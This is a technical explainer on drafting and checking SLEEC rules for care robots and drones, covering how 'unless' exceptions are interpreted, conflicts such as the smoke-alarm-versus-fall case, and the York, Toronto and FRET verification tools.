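These rules make the robot wait for a real answer, but they don't cover a change of mind. If someone says yes and then no within the same minute, the robot is both required to call and forbidden from calling.

In temporal logic the repair is simple. Moving the exception to the right of the arrow gives $\mathbf{G}((e \wedge p) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}(r \vee q))$, so a withdrawal at any time before the deadline discharges the duty. The SLEEC language has no direct way to write this, but a fallback can come close by making the robot look again:

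```
A2 when AssentGiven then SupportCalled within 30 seconds
   otherwise {SupportCalled within 30 seconds unless (not userAssents)}
```

If the person withdraws consent at 0:20, the robot doesn't call, the first limit passes, and at 0:30 it reads userAssents again. The value is now false, so the robot no longer has to call and A2 no longer conflicts with A3. However, the robot may take the full minute to call even when the user never withdraws consent. A lawyer or nurse reviewing the rule is also unlikely to see why it is written this way, so it needs a comment. The repair doesn't help a person who first refuses and then asks for help, because A3's ban is still in force. That case needs a shorter ban, with the robot asking again each time the ban ends.

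### Two exceptions in a row

The SLEEC language allows any number of "unless" clauses, and specialists read a series of them in two incompatible ways. York's fourth drone rule shows the difference:

```
Rule4 when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
      unless personNearby then GoHome
      unless temperature > 35
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the alarm warns people about the filming. If someone is close, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone goes home instead. A temperature above 35 degrees suggests a fire, which outweighs the privacy concern, so the drone may film without restriction.

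Their definition checks the exceptions from last to first, and the last one that holds determines what the drone must do. Toronto's definition gives the same result because it groups the clauses from the left and applies each new exception to everything before it.

*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) describes a tool that brings SLEEC rules into FRET, NASA's software for writing and managing requirements. Mirani and colleagues say they extend the York syntax, but their translation applies an exception only if all the earlier ones hold too. It would split Rule4 into three requirements: sound the alarm if nobody is near; go home if someone is near and it is not hot; and do nothing in particular if someone is near and it is hot.

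| Person nearby? | Temperature | York and Toronto | SLEECinFRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 20°C | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | 20°C | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | 40°C | No duty | No duty |
| No | 40°C | No duty | Sound the alarm |

When nobody is near and it is 40 degrees, a silent drone obeys the rule on York's reading but breaks it on SLEECinFRET's. The difference matters little in an empty warehouse, but it also affects the DAISY rule, which bans examining certain patients "unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency". On York's reading, either exception lifts the ban, which is surely what the drafters meant. On SLEECinFRET's reading, the emergency matters only if the patient has already directed otherwise. An unconscious patient can't direct anything, so the ban would stay in force during the emergency.

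The difference is easy to miss because both readings give the same result for the curtain rule, the field's most popular example. They could differ only when the user is fully dressed and highly distressed. In that case, the robot opens the curtains under York's reading because the user is distressed, and under SLEECinFRET's because the user is dressed.

In York's definition, the process for Rule4 also disallows SoundAlarm while it waits for the drone to go home, because that event appears elsewhere in the rule. A drone that sounds its alarm and then flies home would break York's version of the rule but satisfy Toronto's, which checks only for the required event.

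### The logic of "unless"

SLEECinFRET takes its translation from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyses what "unless" means in English before putting it into logic. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. Listeners tend to infer that she stays away if she is in Rome, but this isn't part of the sentence's meaning, because a speaker can add "though if she's in Rome she may still join remotely" without contradiction.

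Troquard and colleagues adopt the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's account, in which "φ unless ψ" means "if not ψ, then φ". In classical logic this is equivalent to "φ or ψ". It explains why a lone exception permits an action without forbidding or requiring it. The longer form, "φ unless ψ, in which case χ", adds a second claim:

$$(\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi) \wedge (\psi \rightarrow \chi)$$

For a series of exceptions, everything depends on the brackets. Troquard and colleagues place each new exception inside the response of the previous one, so the robot reaches the second exception only if the first holds. With C₀ as the trigger, C₁ and C₂ as the exceptions and O₀, O₁ and O₂ as the matching obligations, the rule becomes:

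- if C₀ and not C₁, then O₀
- if C₀ and C₁ and not C₂, then O₁
- if C₀ and C₁ and C₂, then O₂

A footnote in their paper mentions the other bracketing, in which a later exception applies to everything before it in the rule. York and Toronto use this bracketing. English supports both readings, but a rule can change meaning when someone copies it from one tool to another.

### A rule for a fallen user

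Feng and colleagues use a plain rule for falls, "when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 10 minutes". A more careful drafter might shorten the limit, respect refusals and make sure that a refusal doesn't block help in an emergency:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minute
     unless (not assentToSupportCalls)
     unless emergency
```

Under York's definition, an emergency cancels this rule's duty to call, even for someone who wants help. Most people would expect the robot to call in an emergency, because they would read the rule as "call, unless they refuse, unless it's an emergency". York's definition checks "emergency" first because that exception comes last. The exception has no response of its own, so when it holds, the rule requires nothing. The York paper describes the last clause of the drone rule the same way, saying that no response is required above 35 degrees.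 The result for the calling rule comes from working through the published definitions by hand, not from running either group's software.

| User assents? | Emergency? | York and Toronto | SLEECinFRET | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Call | Call | Call |
| No | No | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Yes | Yes | No duty | Call | Call |
| No | Yes | No duty | No duty | Call |

SLEECinFRET's reading works better for a person who assents, but it still leaves out the person who can't answer. Quine's account shows why bracketing the two bare exceptions differently can't fix the rule. If "unless" just means "or", the rule amounts to "the robot calls, or the user doesn't assent, or there is an emergency", which is true in any emergency, whatever the robot does. The same form works in the DAISY rule under York's reading because both of its exceptions loosen the rule. In the fall rule,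 the emergency is supposed to restore a duty, and a clause with no response can't do that.

The drafter can repair the rule by giving the last exception a response, "unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minute". A single exception is clearer:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minute
     unless ((not assentToSupportCalls) and (not emergency))
```

Both repairs give the intended result in all four cases, however a tool interprets a series of exceptions. They still let the robot call after the person refuses and there is no emergency, because removing the duty to call does not forbid calling. Adding a ban would protect the person's choice, but the ban would still apply if their condition got worse a minute later.

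### Replacing "unless" altogether

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, recommend "if, then, else" instead of "unless", because treating "unless" as a logical connective can turn a double exception into two formulas that aren't equivalent. They give this version of the curtain rule: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them.

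The order of the conditions is now explicit, and the first one that holds determines the outcome. York's reading of Rule4 becomes "if it is above 35 degrees, no duty; else if someone is near, go home; else sound the alarm". SLEECinFRET's reading becomes "if nobody is near, sound the alarm; else if it is 35 degrees or below, go home; else no duty". The drafter has to choose between them, since the notation can express both.

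Drafters should follow Assadi and Inverardi's curtain example rather than their general template. The template turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". In a SLEEC rule, c₀ is the trigger, so the robot would do a₀ whenever the trigger occurred and never reach the exception. The curtain example works because its first condition, "the user is dressed", is the negation of the exception.

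There is also a case for keeping "unless". Getir Yaman and colleagues designed their language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as if-then-else, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. The preference deserves some weight because these experts have to spot bad rules. But people can still misread a rule that is easy to read, as the fall rule shows. A sensible compromise is to let people write "unless" and then show them a table of cases, like the one above, before they approve the rule.

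### More kinds of time: FRETish

Engineers have used FRET for safety-critical systems in aviation, healthcare and space exploration. Its input language, FRETish, is also close to English. A FRETish requirement specifies a component and what it "shall satisfy", under what condition and with what timing. FRETish has more timing options than the SLEEC language, which has only "within".

Part of that choice is the scope, the period in which a requirement applies. SLEECinFRET supports scopes such as "in", "before", "after" and "onlyIn" a given mode. The DAISY ban could apply "in" the consultation and end with the visit, so nobody would have to guess how many minutes a visit takes. The timings include "immediately", "eventually", "always", "never", "until" and "for". A drafter can choose between "immediately" and "eventually", the two meanings that Toronto and York give to a missing limit. With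 "until", a ban can last until the user is dressed.

Mirani and colleagues turn a SLEEC rule with n exceptions into n + 1 FRETish requirements, each with its own timing. If someone edits the original rule, the tool recomputes the others. They also use different names for a duty not to open a window and the absence of a duty to open it, which helps people avoid mistaking a bare exception for a ban.

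Their extension has no "otherwise", however, so for R2 the drafter would have to define a signal for the missed call and write another requirement for the loud alarm. This is workable for one rule, but a drafter writing fifty could easily forget a fallback, and fallbacks matter most in emergencies. For now, the SLEEC language suits rules about what to do when a first attempt fails, and FRETish suits rules that hold throughout an activity.

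### Graded terms: fuzzy norms

Neither notation defines "underdressed" or "highly distressed". A rule in the SLEEC language can test whether distress is above medium on a scale, but other software has to decide where a particular person falls on that scale. Assadi and Inverardi want to make that judgement explicit with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

In their example, a user scores how much each kind of clothing counts towards being dressed: 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.8 for nightwear and 1 for a dress. She sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. The system takes the highest score within each kind, so a second pair of socks adds nothing, and then adds these scores together. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, so she counts as dressed. In a variant with slightly different scores, one sock and a hat total only 0.23. To assess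 distress, the system uses fuzzy rules to combine age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

The clothing scores are a good idea because they let the user define what being dressed means to her. The experts who wrote "dressPreferenceTypeA" left this undefined. The details need more work. The paper's algorithm adds only distinct scores, so if she gave tops and trousers 0.5 each, it would count only one of them and classify her as undressed in a full outfit. The paper's formula would give 1.0. The example also treats any heart rate from 90 to 153 as "medium" for a 40-year-old. That range might suit someone exercising, but a rate of 150 in a person sitting still would worry most nurses.

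Fuzzy logic also doesn't remove the sharp cutoff, because the curtains still either open or stay shut. The cutoff now depends on a threshold and a set of scores, which the user can adjust but a reviewer will find harder to check by eye than "distress above medium". Fuzzy logic is probably most useful for calculating the value of a measure, while the rule itself stays in plain yes-or-no terms.

### Common drafting errors

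Most of these mistakes show up when someone works through a few traces by hand.

| Drafting error | Sign that it has happened |
|---|---|
| The last "unless" should restore a duty but has no response | The most serious case is the one in which the robot has to do nothing |
| Two exceptions can hold independently | Readers disagree about the case where only the later one holds |
| A bare exception stands in for a ban | A robot that does the unwanted thing still obeys the rule |
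| A response has no time limit | Nobody can say when the robot is late |
| A ban has no time limit | The ban lasts for an instant or for ever |
| The drafter counted the fallback's limit from the trigger | Help arrives later than anyone intended, because the two limits add up |
| A fallback follows the last exception without brackets | Nothing is due when the main response fails |
| A measure depends on asking someone | The robot needs the answer before it has had time to ask |
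| The trigger repeats while a situation lasts | The robot makes the same call again and again |

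## Faults a set of rules can have

A set of rules can be faulty even if each rule is well written. For example, R2 can require the ALMI robot to make a call that R3 forbids. Other sets contain no contradiction but leave the robot unable to do its job, or let it cause the harm the drafters wanted to prevent.

Feng and colleagues define most of these faults by the traces that a rule set permits. In the table, $L(R)$ stands for all the traces that obey every rule in the set $R$.

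| Fault | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict (conflict in every situation) | No trace in $L(R)$ ever triggers the rule |
| Situational conflict | Some past that breaks no rule ends with the rule's trigger, and every way of continuing it breaks a rule |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule leaves $L(R)$ unchanged |
| Over-restriction | No trace in $L(R)$ contains a behaviour that the robot exists to provide |
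| Insufficiency | At least one trace in $L(R)$ contains a named harm |
| Unrealizability | No robot can obey $R$ whatever its environment does |

The last condition comes from FRET, the NASA requirements software.

If nobody falls, asks for anything or burns the toast, no rule comes into force, so the robot can't break one. Some trace therefore always obeys all the rules, and checking that one exists isn't enough, so the two kinds of conflict concern what the robot can still do once a trigger has occurred.

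### Conflict in every situation

Two curtain rules from Feng and colleagues' study show the simplest kind of conflict:

```
C1 when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
   unless underDressed
C2 when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

When a dressed user asks, C1 requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the request, but C2 forbids opening them until 40 minutes after it. Only traces in which no dressed user ever asks can obey both rules, so C1 has a vacuous conflict.

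C2 doesn't have one. If the user is underdressed, C1 requires nothing, and the robot can obey both rules by leaving the curtains shut. The conflict is a fault of C1 within this set, but a drafter would probably delete C2 rather than change C1.

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give a similar pair of rules for falls. The first requires a call to emergency support within 2 minutes, and its exception for the most serious emergencies also requires a call. The second forbids calling for 2 minutes if the emergency level is low. The second rule therefore conflicts with the first whenever it applies, while the first can still apply without conflict in more serious falls.

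### Conflict in some situations: the smoke alarm and the fall

R2 and R3 conflict only at certain times. Feng and colleagues define a situation as everything that has happened up to the moment a rule comes into force, plus any assumptions about the later values of measures. A situation does not specify what the robot does next. If the robot cannot obey all the rules whatever it does next, the rule that came into force has a situational conflict.

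Suppose a person falls at 0:00 and doesn't assent to a call. R3 then forbids calling from 0:00 to 4:00, counting both end points, as the Toronto definition does. If the smoke alarm also sounds, R2 requires a call within 2 minutes of the alarm.

| Smoke alarm | Time R2 allows for the call | Lawful time to call |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 0:00 to 2:00 | None |
| 1:00 | 1:00 to 3:00 | None |
| 2:00 | 2:00 to 4:00 | None |
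| 2:30 | 2:30 to 4:30 | After 4:00, up to 4:30 |
| 3:30 | 3:30 to 5:30 | After 4:00, up to 5:30 |

Under the 4-minute ban, the robot therefore cannot call without breaking a rule if the alarm sounds at any time from 0:00 to 2:00. Calinescu and colleagues give a longer period, saying that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within 3 minutes of the fall. Their text also gives the ban as 3 minutes, although their table of rules gives 4. With a 3-minute ban, the conflict would arise only for alarms up to 1 minute after the fall.

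### Testing the published repair

Calinescu and colleagues repair the conflict by shortening the ban to 1 minute. Their revised rule also includes the check for responsiveness described earlier:

```
R3' when PersonOnFloor then SupportCalled within 4 minutes
    unless ((not userAssents) and userResponsive)
    then not SupportCalled within 1 minute
```

This works if the alarm follows the fall. Even if both happen at 0:00, the ban ends at 1:00 and the robot has until 2:00 to call.

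It fails if the alarm comes first, which could easily happen when someone hurries towards a smoking pan and trips. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0:00 and the robot still hasn't called at 1:30, when the user falls, is responsive and refuses help. R2 requires a call by 2:00, but R3' forbids one until 2:30, so any call in the remaining 30 seconds would break R3'.

This meets the definition of a situational conflict. At 1:30 the robot has broken no rule, because R2's time limit hasn't run out and the ban has only just begun. From then on, the robot breaks R3' if it calls by 2:00 and R2 if it doesn't. This result comes from applying the Toronto definition by hand, and Calinescu and colleagues discuss only alarms that follow the fall. York's method should detect the conflict too, since Getir Yaman and colleagues report one of the same form between two drone rules. One rule requires the drone to go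 home within 60 seconds of its battery becoming critical. If the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds into that period, the other rule forbids it to go home for five minutes, which covers the remaining 47 seconds.

A short formula covers every case. Let $B$ be the length of the ban, $D$ the time R2 allows for the call, and $a$ the time of the alarm measured from the fall, with a negative value if the alarm came first. If the robot hasn't called by the time of the fall and $D$ is above zero, the rules conflict when

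$$-D < a \le B - D$$

This range is always $B$ minutes long. Shortening the ban from 4 minutes to 1 therefore shortens the range to 1 minute, but some danger remains however short the ban is. Changing $D$ only moves the range. The smoke rule in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) allows 300 seconds (5 minutes) for the call. With a 4-minute ban, that limit would leave time to call after any alarm that followed the fall, but the rules would conflict if the alarm had sounded between 1 and 5 minutes before the fall.

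### Comparing other repairs

A better repair is to add an exception for smoke, so that the ban doesn't start if the alarm has sounded in the last 2 minutes. The drafter could add "and (not recentSmokeAlarm)" to the exception in R3'. The table compares this repair with other changes.

| Rules | Alarm before the fall, no call yet | Alarm after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 4-minute ban (original) | Conflict if less than 2 minutes before | Conflict if up to 2 minutes after |
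| 1-minute ban (published repair) | Conflict if at least 1 but less than 2 minutes before | No conflict |
| 4-minute ban with smoke exception | No conflict | Conflict if up to 2 minutes after |
| 1-minute ban with smoke exception | No conflict | No conflict |
| 1-minute ban, and R2 requires an immediate call | No conflict | Conflict if up to 1 minute after |
| R2 outranks the ban | No conflict | No conflict |

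The exception works only with the short ban, because the robot reads measures when the fall happens and can't take into account an alarm that sounds a minute later. The measure also has to stay true for the full 2 minutes, even if the detector stops sounding sooner. Otherwise, the conflict returns.

The exception also helps if the robot repeatedly reports the same person on the floor. Under the Toronto definition, each report starts a new 1-minute ban, so reports every 50 seconds would keep a ban continuously in force. With the exception, no new ban can start in the 2 minutes after an alarm, and any earlier ban ends in time for the call.

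Requiring an immediate call on smoke makes R2 impossible to obey whenever the alarm sounds during a ban. It is better to keep the 2-minute limit in the rule and build the robot to call as soon as no ban is in force.

Giving R2 priority works for every alarm time and any length of ban. Calinescu and colleagues describe this priority as part of the robot's runtime software, which blocks the call after a refusal unless a concurrent smoke alarm takes precedence. But the text of R3' doesn't mention the priority, and the SLEEC language has no way to rank one rule above another. A nurse who reviews the rules won't see the priority, and software that checks only the rules will still find the conflict.

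Shortening the ban also weakens the protection of a refusal after every fall, including the great majority with no smoke. Once the minute is up, the robot may phone for help against the person's wishes. A team that wants to protect a refusal for four minutes could make the robot ask again each minute and start a new 1-minute ban after each refusal. Each ban would include the smoke exception.

The conflict may also come from the choice of names. SupportCalled covers both medical help and help with a fire, but someone who refuses an ambulance hasn't refused the fire brigade. If the robot can contact the two services separately, the drafters could declare a separate event for each. R3 would then forbid only the medical call, and the conflict would disappear without a compromise. If there is only one support line, the drafters still have to choose.

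### A conflict on one definition only

Two rules can conflict under York's definition but not under Toronto's. Under York's, they conflict if enforcing both can bring the robot to a state where no further event is possible, or where time can pass but nothing else can happen.

Getir Yaman and colleagues give an example in which the rules have no time limits. The drone's battery becomes critical while a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 degrees. One rule requires the drone to go home, and another requires it to sound its alarm. As with Rule4 earlier, York's process for each rule blocks the other rule's event until its own event has occurred, so the drone can do neither. Under the Toronto definition, a rule with no time limit must be obeyed immediately, and the drone can obey both rules by doing both things at the same time.

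The drafters have to decide which result they want. If the alarm would bother people on the route home, the conflict is real and the rules should include an explicit ban. If a noisy flight home is acceptable, the drafters can ignore the report.

### Redundancy

A redundant rule adds nothing to the rest of the set. Feng and colleagues show this by splitting the curtain task into two steps:

```
C1 when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
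   unless underDressed
C3 when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain unless underDressed
C4 when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

When a dressed user asks, C3 requires the signal immediately and C4 requires the curtains to open by minute 20. Any robot that obeys C3 and C4 therefore meets C1's limit of 30 minutes, which makes C1 redundant. C1 would not be redundant if C4 allowed 40 minutes, because the robot could then open the curtains at minute 35, which would satisfy C3 and C4 but break C1.

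Neither C3 nor C4 alone makes C1 redundant. York's definition compares one rule with one other, so it doesn't cover this case. The redundancy also depends on Toronto's convention for missing limits. On York's reading, the signal in C3 could come at minute 15 and the curtains could open at minute 35, so C1 would still be needed.

The two conventions can even make different rules redundant. Getir Yaman and colleagues compare two drone rules that require an alarm when filming starts near a person, one with no time limit and one with a limit of 2 seconds. Under York's convention, the rule without a limit is weaker and therefore redundant. Under Toronto's, that rule requires the alarm at once, so the 2-second rule is redundant. A team that deleted the 2-second rule following Toronto's convention and then used York's tools would have no deadline for the alarm.

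Redundancy is the least harmful of these faults, and a redundant rule is sometimes worth keeping. Only C1 states that the user must get a result within 30 minutes. If someone deleted C1 and an engineer later changed C4 to 40 minutes, that guarantee would be lost without anyone deciding to drop it. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that redundant rules can help people understand a set, though checking a design doesn't require them.

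### Over-restriction

To test for over-restriction, people must first write down what the robot is for, in a statement that Feng and colleagues call a "fact". Unlike a rule, which specifies what must follow if its trigger occurs, a fact states that an event does occur and describes what happens around it. The set of rules is over-restrictive if no trace can satisfy the fact and obey all the rules.

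In one example, the robot should stay with a person for at least 30 minutes after a fall. One rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall, and another requires it to leave within 15 minutes of the call. Even if the robot waits the full 10 minutes to call, it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't stay for 30.

This fault is easy to repair badly. If the drafters let the robot stay for 25 minutes after the call, the set of rules passes the check, because a robot that calls at minute 10 can stay until minute 35. But a robot that calls immediately still has to leave by minute 25. To stay for 30 minutes, a robot would have to leave the person without help for more than five minutes. The drafters should instead start the 15 minutes when help arrives, which is probably what they meant.

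A more dangerous case is an unresponsive person, who can't assent to a call. The ban on calling for this person lasts only 4 minutes, and R3 allows a call after that, although Calinescu and colleagues say that no trace permits one. The set is over-restrictive for the purpose "call within 4 minutes for an unresponsive person". The check must also include the fact that an unresponsive person doesn't assent, because software otherwise treats responsiveness and assent as unrelated. R3' repairs the fault, provided that the robot has determined whether the person is responsive by the time the rule comes into force.

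### Insufficiency

A rule set is insufficient if the robot can obey every rule and still cause a named harm. C1 alone is insufficient to protect an underdressed user, because its exception does not forbid opening the curtains. If an underdressed user asks at minute 0 and the robot opens the curtains at minute 2, it has broken no rule.

The drafter can add a ban to the exception, so that the robot must not open the curtains for 30 minutes if the user is underdressed at the time of the request. This prevents the first harm, but a user who is dressed at minute 0 might start changing at minute 10. The revised rule still allows the robot to open the curtains at minute 20 and requires it to open them by minute 30, however little the user is wearing.

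Whether a check detects this depends on how people describe the harm. A check for "the user asks while underdressed and the curtains open" misses it, but a check for "the curtains open while the user is underdressed" detects it. Describing the harmful moment is generally safer than describing the events that usually lead to it.

People may also disagree about whether something is a harm. When stakeholders reviewed possible harms in Feng and colleagues' case studies, one question was whether it was harmful to let patients disconnect their health sensors. A doctor might want a rule against disconnecting them, while a patient might consider the rule itself harmful.

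Fixing one fault can cause another, so drafters need to test the whole set of rules again after each repair. Adding a rule can only reduce the set of permitted traces, so it can fix insufficiency but not over-restriction or a vacuous conflict. Loosening or removing a rule can fix those two but may permit a harm that the old wording prevented. Stakeholders in the same case studies repaired faults mostly by adding rules (60% of changes) and rarely by removing them (10%).

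### Consistent but not realizable

A robot doesn't control when people fall or what they ask for, so requirements are realizable only if some robot could obey them whatever its environment does.

Mirani and colleagues illustrate the difference between consistent and realizable requirements with a nursing-home robot. The home's general rule is that the robot must not open a window when the temperature is below freezing. Another rule requires the robot to open the window when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it must not. These requirements are consistent, because the robot can obey them all on a warm day. They aren't realizable, because a dressed user may ask on a freezing day, and the robot would then have to both open the window and keep it shut.

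The published repair changes the second rule so that a request creates a duty only when it isn't freezing. The requirements then pass FRET's realizability check. The published wording still has a gap, because it uses one name for opening the window and another, "do_not_open_window", for the duty to keep it shut, and no requirement links the two. On a warm day with an undressed user, software could set both to true and still satisfy every requirement, unless the drafters add a rule that both can never be true together.

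A check for situational conflicts would also find the clash over the frozen window, but a set of rules can have a situational conflict and still be realizable. A situational conflict means that a robot can reach a point where it must break a rule, even though it has broken none so far. Realizability means that some robot can avoid every such trap. With R2 and R3', a fall can trap a robot that waits 90 seconds before reporting smoke, but not one that calls as soon as no ban is in force, as long as it reports each fall only once. The published repair therefore leaves a conflict that a well-designed robot can avoid. With the original 4-minute ban, no design can avoid the conflict, because an alarm one minute after a refusal leaves even the fastest robot no permitted time to call.

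### When a conflict is a choice between values

Correcting a name or a number resolves some conflicts between rules, but others remain because the people who wrote the rules want incompatible things. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The patient asks the system to stop while it rates the health risk as high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, but another blocks the notification because the patient wants privacy and hasn't agreed to involve anyone else. The paper describes this as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting autonomy and privacy.

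No rewording can satisfy both rules here, because the robot must either notify the caregiver against the patient's wishes or stay silent and accept the risk. A compromise, such as warning the patient first and waiting ten minutes, only delays that choice unless the patient changes their mind.

Asking what a competent human carer would do with the same information helps to recognise a conflict like this. A carer could call the fire brigade without calling an ambulance, so this part of the smoke conflict comes from the wording of the rules. The conflict between telling the family and keeping the patient's secret doesn't come from the wording, because a carer couldn't do both either.

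Silva Junior and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate such conflicts and record the decision with its reasons. They separate "hard ethics", fixed constraints such as safety and certification, from "soft ethics", values open to trade-offs such as autonomy, privacy and fairness. The distinction helps when someone proposes to trade away a legal duty. But fixing safety while leaving autonomy negotiable could settle many disputes before the discussion starts. If safety always takes priority, the robot calls an ambulance after every fall and R3's exception has no purpose.

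A precise description of a conflict between rules gives people a specific question to decide, such as whether the robot should call for help when there is smoke in the kitchen but the person on the floor has just told it not to.

Software can also report a conflict that distracts from a worse fault. In another example from Silva Junior and colleagues, a patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule requires tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of the start command, and another forbids it when the new consent settings take effect. They treat this as a clash between the patient's new wishes and the goal of monitoring. But the ban as printed has no time limit, so under Toronto's convention it lasts only an instant. The rules then conflict only if the new settings take effect exactly 300 seconds after the start command and tracking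 hasn't begun. In the example, tracking is already under way, so the system has met the first rule and the ban doesn't make it stop. The worse fault is that the system can obey both rules and keep tracking a patient who no longer consents to it.

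## Running the checks on a rule set: methods, cost and results

Working out the smoke conflict between R2 and R3 by hand took several tables. One rule set for the ALMI robot has 39 rules, which make 741 pairs, and some faults involve three rules. Researchers have therefore built software to search for faults. The York tool, SLEECVAL, steps through time second by second and looks for a point where the rules leave the robot no permitted move. The Toronto tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, treats the rules as logical statements and looks for a contradiction. The method affects which faults a team finds and how long the search takes.

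### York: two rules and a ticking clock

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a notation from the 1970s for describing processes that run side by side and interact through shared events. Tock-CSP adds an event called "tock", which marks the passing of one unit of time (one second in the York tool).

Each rule becomes a small process that waits for its trigger, reads the measures it needs, and then allows only what the rule permits. Once the response has happened or the ban has ended, the process waits for its trigger again. To look for a conflict, the tool runs the processes for two rules in parallel, so that an event they share can happen only if both allow it. FDR, a model checker for finite models, then automatically explores every state the pair can reach.

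FDR checks for conflicts like the earlier one between two drone rules, one sending the drone home when its battery is critical and one keeping it away after an alarm.

1. The battery becomes critical. The first process now allows at most 60 tocks before the drone goes home.
2. After 13 tocks, the alarm sounds. The second process now blocks the return home for 300 tocks.
3. After another 47 tocks, the first process allows no more time to pass until the drone goes home, and the second still doesn't allow it to go home.

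No event can happen at this point, not even a tick of the clock. This is a deadlock, and FDR prints the events that led to it as a counterexample.

Rules without deadlines never prevent time from passing, so two of them can block each other while the tocks continue forever. The tool therefore runs a separate check for states where only time can pass. To find redundancy, it compares the behaviours that two rules allow. If one rule allows everything the other allows, it adds no restriction, and the tool reports it as redundant.

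FDR needs a finite model, so someone has to give every numeric measure a range and every constant a value. A careless choice can hide a fault. Getir Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example range. If a team used it for the drone's temperature, the check would never reach the exception in Rule4 for temperatures above 35 degrees. Similarly, if a household can set a constant such as the length of the ban in R3, the team has to repeat the check for each length it wants to allow.

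The published definition of the conflict check also fixes each measure at the first value that either rule reads. A rule for temperatures below 25 degrees can therefore never clash with one for temperatures above 35, even though a fire could heat a room that much while the first rule's ban is still in force. The software may be less limited, because the explanation given for its run times assumes that measures can change at every tock.

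### Toronto: one search over the whole set

Feng and colleagues don't simulate a clock. They translate all the rules into one formula and ask whether any trace makes it true. Their logic treats each occurrence of an event as an object with a time, and each reading of the measures as an object with a time and a set of values. Rule C1, which requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed, becomes:

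$$\forall q\,\exists m\,\big(m.t = q.t \wedge (\neg m.\mathit{underDressed} \rightarrow \exists o\,(q.t \le o.t \le q.t + 30))\big)$$

Here $q$ is a request, $m$ is a reading of the measures and $o$ is an opening of the curtains. The formula means that every request has a reading at the same moment, and that if the user isn't underdressed in that reading, the curtains open within 30 minutes after the request.

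For most faults, the software adds one statement to the formulas for the rules and passes the result to a solver called LEGOS:

| Fault | What the solver tests | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, and this rule comes into force | No trace fits |
| Redundancy | All the other rules, and the robot breaks this one | No trace fits |
| Over-restriction | All the rules, and the robot fulfils its purpose | No trace fits |
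| Insufficiency | All the rules, and the harm happens | Some trace fits |

If no trace fits, LEGOS produces a proof. For C1 and C2, the curtain rules with the vacuous conflict, the proof starts with a request from a dressed user and derives the contradiction from the two time limits. The software highlights the words in the rules that each step of the proof came from.

The unhighlighted words are also useful. Suppose one rule requires a call within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires a call within 20 minutes if the user is at home. The second rule is redundant wherever the user is, so the proof doesn't use "at home" and the software doesn't highlight it. The drafter can see that changing this condition won't remove the redundancy.

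Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver would have to show that every possible continuation breaks a rule, which a single trace can't do. The software instead looks for a simpler pattern, a moment when a rule comes into force but another unavoidable duty already blocks its response for all the time available. Feng and colleagues argue that every conflict found this way is real, but they acknowledge that the method misses some. A robot may be free to act now but still be heading for a conflict, because another rule will soon make it do something that starts a new ban. Feng and colleagues call these conflicts "transitive" and leave them to future work. A finding of no situational conflicts is therefore less conclusive than a finding of no vacuous conflicts, which comes with a proof.

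### What the difference in method costs

Checking two rules at a time misses faults that depend on three, such as the redundancy of C1. A pairwise check is better at finding conflicts, but it doesn't show whether a third rule prevents the conflict or makes it certain. The experts who tried the York tool still liked seeing two rules at a time, because working through a large set all at once can be overwhelming.

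The Toronto method handles long times and large numbers better. A limit of 30 days is just a number in an inequality, while in the York model it is about 2.6 million tocks. The Toronto solver also needs no range for a measure. Because its version of the language allows a measure as a time limit, a drafter could in principle leave the length of R3's ban open and search all lengths at once. However, there is no general guarantee that such a search in first-order logic will finish. FDR's search of a finite model always ends in principle, though it may take impractically long.

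Because York chose tock-CSP, engineers can also later describe the robot's control software in the same notation and compare it with the rules.

### FRET: realizability and generated tests

With SLEECinFRET, the tool by Mirani and colleagues, a user picks "SLEEC requirement" from a menu, writes the rule and can then run FRET's realizability check.

The main advantage of this check is that it covers SLEEC rules and ordinary requirements together. In the nursing-home example, the ban on opening windows in freezing weather was an ordinary FRETish requirement, and the rule about the user's request was a SLEEC rule. FRET found the clash between them and gave a counterexample. A team using either of the other tools would first have to rewrite the ban as a SLEEC rule with a trigger.

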